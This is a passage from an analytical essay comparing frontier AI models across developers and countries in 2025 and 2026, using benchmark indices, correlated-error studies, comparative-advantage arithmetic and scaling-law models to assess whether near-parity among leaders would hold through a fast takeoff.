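| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 5 |
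| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | More than 5 |

The delay for GPT-4 is uncertain because its score has a wide margin of error, and Epoch AI's earlier calculation puts the delay at 14 months. Either way, the Chinese lag fell steeply during 2024. Since then it has moved between roughly four and nine months without a clear trend. The large convergence between the two countries was over by the time R1 drew wide attention to it, and China appears to have kept pace since then rather than caught up further.

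The number of Chinese companies keeping pace grew after R1. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the company with the highest Chinese score changed ten times, among Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI also noticed this growing depth when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, judging it the most capable Chinese model at that point, though still behind the leading American ones. K2 Thinking outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, by 93 per cent to 92, but it solved only 40 per cent of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, against GPT-5's 74 per cent.

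Epoch AI also found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, wherever they came from, were on average three months, or about seven ECI points, behind the best models of any kind. For January to May 2026, it put their average lag behind closed models at four months, or eight points. The Arena gap between the best closed and open-weight models fell from 174 points in May 2023 to a low of 7 in August 2024, but it has since widened more clearly, to 49 in March 2026.

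Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these lags of three and four months are surprisingly short next to the seven-month Chinese average. Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose open-weight models were close to the frontier in 2024. The figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile with each other. At 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is a lag of nearly seven months. Epoch AI compared those eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore probably too short, and six or seven would fit the rest of the evidence better.

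### Whether the two countries traded places

In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Both claims can be true because they use different scales and different standards for ranking a model first.

Stanford HAI relied largely on the Arena, where the gap between the best American and Chinese models was sometimes so small that a few more votes, or different voters, could reverse the order. Even so, its own figures only weakly support the claim. It wrote that DeepSeek had briefly matched and surpassed the top American systems by February 2025, but its scores for that month put DeepSeek's R1 five points behind. The claim also refers to "rankings" in the plural, and a Chinese model can be first in one ranking,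 such as coding, mathematics or images, while American models lead overall.

Epoch AI used a single overall index and counted a model as frontier only if it had the highest score to date. It found no Chinese model at the frontier up to December 2025, and its later data, which run to August 2026, show none either. Benchmarks also include tasks hard enough to separate models that voters can barely tell apart.

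Epoch AI's version is the better guide to who might pull ahead in a takeoff, because a developer needs the strongest model on difficult work to gain such a lead. Stanford HAI's version shows that, for much of what people ask of a chatbot, they could have switched between the best American and Chinese models at certain times and noticed very little difference.

### Kimi K3

Chinese models had already been gaining for several weeks when the announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the debate. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated that the performance gap had fallen from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. The percentages mean little, but the direction is informative if the analysts used the same scale throughout.

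K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Axios reported that America's lead was "gone". K3 won the Arena's front-end coding test, and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the Arena's general text ranking while costing 40 per cent less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the count probably overstates K3's relative strength, and K3 still lost to Fable 5 on about two-thirds of the benchmarks.

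K3 scores 157.3 on the ECI, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That put K3 about five months behind the frontier at release, whereas DeepSeek V4 was about nine months behind in April. K3 also moved Moonshot to third place among all developers, narrowly ahead of Google. DW described China as having gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind. The five-year figure is hard to reconcile with the ECI, on which Chinese developers matched even GPT-4 within a year and a half.

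Government tests were less favorable to K3. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI ran two cyber security tests on the model. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

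The other test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. A model gets partial credit for steps towards an attack, such as crashing the program. The hardest outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

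K3 scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench. OpenAI later reported 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI ran those tests itself, so the conditions may differ from those in the government tests. Because the benchmark is public, OpenAI also worried that its models might have seen some of the flaws during training. But the UK AISI and CAISI, neither of which had a product to sell, found the same pattern in their comparison.

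K3 was close to the best American models at building web pages but far behind them at breaking into software. Three of the four findings that made headlines in July came from Arena votes or Moonshot's own tests, whereas the cyber tests measured long, difficult work where a partial answer is of little use. The cyber results deserve more weight in judging military or strategic power, although they cover only one field.

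K3 also fell in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The models above it came from four American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI). Such a fall is usual once the leaders release new models.

### Open-weight models and cyber security

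A model can score far below the leaders on a test and still be only months behind them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two other Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

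This is compatible with K3's poor results, even though K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both government tests, because the leaders had just made a large advance. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from before those jumps, and UK AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them as quickly.

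Later evidence suggests that open-weight models are following closed ones, perhaps a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Epoch AI and UK AISI used different tests, so the two ranges don't prove that the lag has grown. Epoch AI also gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. This was easier than finding a flaw unaided, because a fix reveals where the flaw is, but much harder than making a program crash.

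The lag was similar in at least one unrelated field. On a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones in September 2026.

### The position at the end of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the three largest American developers were almost level on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 points, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Google had been more than five points behind the frontier in August, and was now closer to it than at any time since February.

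Differences of a point or two on this index mean very little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164 instead of 166. Epoch AI revises its estimates as it collects more results, and the revisions can be larger than the gaps between leaders. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, scored 155.1 in the May 2026 data and 152.6 in the September data.

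In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These models then had the two highest ECI scores, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tested them and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the same two models highest, with Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Google's best model was therefore ahead of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship until that month, which scored about 57.

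Estimates of China's position in these months vary widely. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because the first figure is a percentage difference in scores and the second is the upper end of a forecast in months. CAISI's most recent general estimate, from May, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, but K3 was clearly better than V4. A gap of five to eight months seems the most reasonable estimate for late 2026, with more uncertainty than in August because the American models have changed so much since.

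### Near-parity among many or between two

A much harder test suggests that the group at the front may be small. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks from 11 fields where the firm expects advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law, finance, software engineering and AI research. The best model on launch day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12 per cent.

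Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4 per cent. The best model from any other developer was Gemini 4 Carbon, in fifth place with 10.9 per cent, and every Chinese model scored lower. They concluded that Astra and Fable were "decisively above all other models" in raw intelligence.

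The word "decisively" is a little strong. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, Astra's score has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. Astra's lead over Fable is well within that margin, and Fable's lead over Carbon might be, but Astra's lead over Carbon probably isn't. But Astra and Fable may be better than their scores suggest, because their safety systems block some of the tasks in biology, cyber security and AI alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also took all four top places, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if Google were level with them.

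Astra's odds of success on GDPx are about twice Carbon's, but the two models are only two points apart on the Intelligence Index. Both results can be accurate, because strong models score closer together on easier tests.

Even on GDPx, the lag may be short. Carbon scores just below Opus 5.5, which was already out in October, and the top score rose from 12 to 19.3 per cent in less than four weeks. At that pace, a developer can have half the leader's odds of success and still be only a month or two behind.

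Whether frontier developers are near parity depends on how large a lag the term allows. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong claim to be equal on the hardest work. Google is level with them on some broad measures and somewhat behind on GDPx. If a lag of around half a year still counts as near-parity, eight developers qualified in August 2026, five American and three Chinese, and Z.ai was not far outside the group. The first premise of the parity argument is true in that looser sense. A six-month lag would be among the shorter ones in Bostrom's table of Cold War technology races, but it would still be long enough for a leader to finish a fast takeoff alone.

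## Whether the leading models have the same skills

Two models with the same overall score could have different strengths. Overall scores therefore can't show whether the leading models are general and alike, which is the second premise of the parity argument.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Principal component analysis is a method for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, with the weights set so that these sums differ as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give larger differences.) This weighted sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the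 first, and so on.

If *k* benchmarks vary equally and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

With 30 unrelated benchmarks, that share is about 3 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is 52 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied the method to the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest problems. A model that does well on one of these tests therefore tends to do well on the others. Few models had scores for every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may make the data look more regular than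 full results would.

In a separate calculation, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

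Both results partly reflect the passage of time. Across children aged six to sixteen, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because older children are better at both, but we can't infer much from that about whether two ten-year-olds have the same strengths. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its correlations, which tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates. The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

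The variation left after the first component is more relevant to trade. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

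Epoch AI considered two explanations for the dominant first component. One is that a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer that improves it improves them all. The other is that the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Claudiness is slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the second is right, the leading models will stay alike only while each developer has the money and computing power to train for every important field. A shortage of either could bring specialization back.

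### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by field

Epoch AI also publishes ECI scores for single fields. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's ability using only the benchmarks in one field. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

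In September 2026, Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Astra scored 170 in mathematics.

The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so a three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. Three points is also about the margin of error on a leading model's overall score, and a score for one field should be even less certain because it can depend on as few as two benchmarks. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores, equal to about five months of progress, is more likely to reflect a real difference.

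Other tests give mixed support for Fable's lead in software. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents (2026). On Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, Astra scored 59 per cent and Fable 52. But in November Kan and colleagues described Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as bad at software engineering, even though it had the best overall score on their GDPx benchmark. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude have been strong in software. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

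The two companies' models therefore seem to have different strengths, but the differences are too small to count as specialization. A specialist would rank first in its own field and far down the list elsewhere. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in physics reasoning, factual knowledge and a broad test of expert questions. Astra was first and Fable second in building interactive 3D scenes. Kimi K3 has a more uneven profile, strong at web pages and weak at cyber attacks, but that makes it a weaker general model rather than a specialist the leaders need.

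### Shared mistakes and similar answers

Two models with equal scores can also know different things. If each gets 80 per cent on a test but they fail on different questions, each can answer the questions the other gets wrong. A second model adds very little if it fails on the same questions and gives the same wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

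| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those shared features. On the HELM data, their equation predicts 60 per cent agreement for two average models from different companies, and 74 per cent for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

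Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers devised a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

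Random choice is a weak baseline, however. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and an answer key may be wrong, so that every good model is marked wrong for the same answer. Strong models get few easy questions wrong, so tempting options and faulty keys probably account for a larger share of their errors. The high agreement doesn't prove that the models have the same internal flaws, but the cause matters little to someone hoping that a second model will correct the first.

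Models tested on Colombian law made many of the same mistakes, but some answered questions that the best model got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The best of 15 models was right on 90.5 per cent of questions, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Someone who always knew which model to trust could have cut the error rate from 9.5 per cent to 1.6 per cent. That is an upper limit on the gain from combining the models, because no one knows in advance which to trust, and among 15 models some will pick the right option by luck.

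Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers each chose a model at random from the same set, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the models' agreement is reasonable, since some applicants are less suitable for the job. Still, an applicant rejected by one model can't count on a rival developer's model to judge differently.

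The evidence from creative writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant image and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. (Some answers contained several images.)

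Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* treated two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But even when answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent passed that threshold. The answers in *Artificial Hivemind* passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt did not account for all of their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested, and that changing the prompt made answers more varied. They concluded that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind.

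Neither study compared the models with people, who might also describe time as a river. Wenger and Kenett (2025) made that comparison on creative tasks. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did. This supports the claim that the models have similar habits, but a model's errors are stronger evidence about its abilities than its habits are.

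### What the models could gain from trade

The economic theory of comparative advantage shows how much these differences could matter. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task than other producers would. Even a producer that is worse at every task can have a comparative advantage in one of them.

Suppose developers A and B each have 100 hours of computer time, and every project needs one mathematics task and one software task. In an hour, A's model can do *a* mathematics tasks or one software task, while B's can do one mathematics task or *a* software tasks. Working alone, each developer divides its time to do equal numbers of the two tasks, and completes 100*a*/(1 + *a*) projects. If A does all the mathematics and B all the software, they complete 100*a* projects together, or 50*a* each. Trade raises output by a fraction (*a* − 1)/2.

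| Advantage *a* | Projects each completes alone | Projects each gets with trade | Gain from trade | Projects A completes alone with both computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 100 |
| 1.1 | 52.4 | 55 | 5% | 104.8 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 75 | 25% | 120 |
| 3 | 75 | 150 | 100% | 150 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 500 | 450% | 181.8 |

The gain depends on a difference between the two profiles, so there is none when they are equal. There would still be none if A's model were twice as fast as B's at both tasks, because each developer would still give up one mathematics task for every software task.

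The ECI scores allow a rough estimate of *a* for the leading models. Lee's summary gives no mathematics score for Fable, so the estimate assumes that Fable trails Astra in mathematics by three points, the same margin by which Astra trails Fable in software. On work where the better model succeeds half the time, a model three points behind would succeed 44 per cent of the time if the test had a shallow slope like WeirdML's, and 35 per cent if it had a steep slope like ARC-AGI's. If developers can recognize failures and try again, output is proportional to the success rate, so *a* is 1.14 or 1.44 and the gain from trade is 7 or 22 per cent. On easy tasks, where both models nearly always succeed, the gain is close to zero. On very hard tasks, it could reach 44 per cent with the steep slope.

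Costs provide another estimate. On the main Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and GPT-6 Astra $3.26, for the same overall score. On the coding index, Fable cost about $11.80 and Astra $7.09. Fable was 2.3 times as expensive on general work but only 1.7 times as expensive on coding. It therefore has a comparative advantage in coding, even though it cost more at both. In the example, this difference corresponds to an *a* of about 1.18 and a gain of 9 per cent. These are customer prices, which include profit, so they are only a rough guide to what the developers give up.

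A gain of 10 or 20 per cent would be worth a lot of money to a large company, but it makes a developer only weakly dependent on its rival's model, especially because the dependence need not last. A developer that lost access to the model would be about three points worse off in one field, and it could make up that loss in under three months at the frontier's recent pace.

### Substitutes and complements

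Two goods are complements if having one makes the other more useful, as with a lock and its key. They are substitutes if one can replace the other. Specialist AI systems that trade with each other would be complements, but near-equal general models are mostly substitutes.

This removes one protection that weaker parties have under the specialization argument. If *a* is 10, A's output falls from 500 projects to about 91 when B disappears, so A has a strong reason to keep B in business. If *a* is 1.1, A's output falls only from 55 to 52.4.

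A might also gain from taking B's computers. The last column of the table shows what A would produce if it ran its own model on all 200 hours of computer time. If *a* is 1.1, it would complete 104.8 projects, almost twice as many as it gets from trade. A does better by trading only if *a* is above 3. Trade probably offers even less protection than this suggests, because a developer that captured its rival's computers might also get a copy of the rival's model, and could then do both kinds of work equally well. However, the calculation leaves out the cost and danger of the seizure. Because *a* is so close to 1, A would lose little if trade ended, so almost all the deterrence would have to come from that cost and danger.

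A defender of the parity argument can reply that competition restrains the suppliers of similar models. Customers who can easily switch to a rival don't have to accept whatever terms the leader sets. If a rival sells its model at cost *c*, and the leader's model is worth an extra *v* to a customer, the leader can charge that customer at most *c* + *v*. As the models become more alike, *v* shrinks, and so does the premium the leader can charge. Under specialization, by contrast, the only supplier of an essential skill could demand a very high price.

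Recent prices fit this account only loosely. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at two and a half times the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol (a token is a short piece of text). In November, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor and 20 per cent cheaper. Competition from Anthropic and Google may have forced the cut, but lower running costs could also explain it.

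Competition can restrain a leader only if its rivals stay in business, don't collude with it, and have enough computing capacity to serve customers who switch. It limits the leader's prices but doesn't protect the rivals, and a price war could bankrupt the weaker ones. It also has little effect on a developer that keeps its best model for its own use, because that model has no customers who could switch to a rival.

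## Why followers catch up

The parity argument depends on near-parity lasting through a takeoff, so it matters why followers have kept up until now. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, some causes of convergence would continue and others would stop. A follower could still buy its own chips, for example, but it could not train on those models' answers.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate its effect from that of private techniques. They collected the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then fitted this equation:

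ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and *C* is its training compute. The term *δ* depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term *ν* depends only on the developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The term *ε* captures whatever is specific to the individual model.

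The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. If a leader scores 80 per cent, a developer with the same methods and a tenth of the compute should score roughly 65 per cent.

Dividing any of the other terms by *β* converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, so a developer in late 2024 needed about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) than one in early 2023 to get the same score. The largest company effect, Nvidia's, was 1.41, which is equivalent to a factor of about 61 in compute.

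Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Company effects explained 14 to 18 per cent, depending on whether the sample included small developers, and nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where it accounted for 77 per cent of the score of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent of the score of the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues base their main finding, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, on these figures. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, far more than any gain from better techniques.

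The factor of 61 compares Nvidia, whose efficient models are small, with a group of minor developers, so it is weak evidence about the gap between OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's own company effect was about a factor of ten, but its standard error was so large that the data are compatible with no advantage.

The study has other limits. It leaves out reasoning models, because no one had data on the compute they use while answering. Adding ten of them to the analysis made frontier progress look less dependent on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The compute figures for big closed models are unofficial estimates, but the main results hold without them. The equation also can't show where a company's efficiency came from. If a developer trained its model on a stronger model's answers, the equation would count the benefit as that developer's secret sauce.

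A follower can buy more chips without the leader sharing or releasing anything. Extra compute can explain how rich companies catch up with one another, but not how companies with far less money stay within months of the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

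### Diminishing returns

One possible explanation is that extra compute buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that even a developer whose budget never grows will end up close to the leader. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. For a model that uses its compute well, they took the formula to be

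*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No model can reduce the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss above 1.7, called the reducible loss, by only 30 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. Both developers benefit, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year on a constant budget. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.57 a year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. If both start with effective compute *C*₀, the gap in loss after *t* years is

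Δ*L* = 1070 × [(3.92^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)].

Suppose that each starts with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations.

| Years | Leader's spending | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
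| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The leader's advantage in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks permanently. By year 15, the leader spends 200 million times as much as the follower, but its advantage is only a sixth of its peak.

Some evidence fits this pattern. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less before. Gundlach and colleagues' own data were mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price, the best had moved much closer to the frontier on MMLU-Pro. But among models with similar numbers of parameters, the gap to the frontier looked constant or growing.

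A year later, a group that included all three of them showed that the conclusion depends on what one measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that on any score with an upper limit, such as a percentage, the two developers must converge, because both approach the same limit. The length of task that a model can finish has no such limit. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the model fails each one with probability *ε*, independently of the others. The longest task it completes with probability *q* then has

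*n* = ln *q*/ln(1 − *ε*) ≈ −ln *q*/*ε*

steps. At even odds of success, a model that fails 1 per cent of steps can manage 69 of them, and one that fails 0.1 per cent can manage 693. On a task of 500 steps, the weaker model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time and the stronger one 61 per cent, although their accuracy on a single step differs by less than one percentage point.

In this simple model, the failure rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss, so the ratio between the leader's and follower's losses matters more than the difference. In the table, the leader could handle tasks 2.7 times as long as the follower's after five years, 7 times as long after ten and 19 times as long after fifteen. This advantage in task length grows without limit even as the difference in loss shrinks toward zero.

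The numbers are only illustrative, because the steps in a real task are not independent and models can notice and repair their mistakes. But the objection is still serious for the parity argument. Equal exam scores would be enough for many customers, but a takeoff would depend on long research projects, where small error rates add up. Gundlach and colleagues themselves allowed that tiny differences in loss might decide a contest between adversaries, and they were unsure whether their model applies to systems that learn by trial and error rather than from human text.

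Diminishing returns also help a follower much less if better algorithms don't reach it. If the follower in the table benefited only from better chips, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any shared progress still makes results on a score with an upper limit converge eventually, but this could take decades.

Most real followers do increase their budgets. Suppose the leader has *k* times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and the effective compute of each grows *G*-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after ln *k*/ln *G* years. With *G* at 14, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of ten and a half months. The measured Chinese lag of five to eight months corresponds to a disadvantage of only three- to sixfold. If the true ratio is about ten, something else has made up a factor of roughly two or three.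 This estimate is rough because the growth rates come from older data and outsiders don't know the budgets of individual training runs.

### Ideas and people

Followers could make up part of that factor by inventing better methods. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. Developers short of chips have good reason to look for such savings. But Epoch AI doubted that poorer developers innovate faster overall. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute budget on experiments. The leaders also pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google introduced scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models built on the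 transformer.

Copying is easier than inventing because published papers describe methods, and researchers who change employers bring knowledge that seldom gets into papers, such as which approaches failed. Even a product launch with no technical explanation can help rivals, because they learn that the effort can succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

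Reasoning models are the best-documented case. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and hid most of their reasoning from users. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for the full o1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At the end of March, 200 days after o1-preview's release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on the ECI and took first place from o1. By then o1 had led for just over three months, the second-longest run, after GPT-4's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

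Followers took longer to catch up on a different set of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmarks that were popular when reasoning models were new into a single score. R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, and no open-weight model closed that gap until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

Cloutier and colleagues then repeated the exercise for models that work as agents. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They concluded that followers take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. The direction seems right, but three eras are very little evidence, and the drop from eight and a half months to six is well short of half. On the same composite, Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5, but Cloutier and colleagues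 prefer Fable for their own work.

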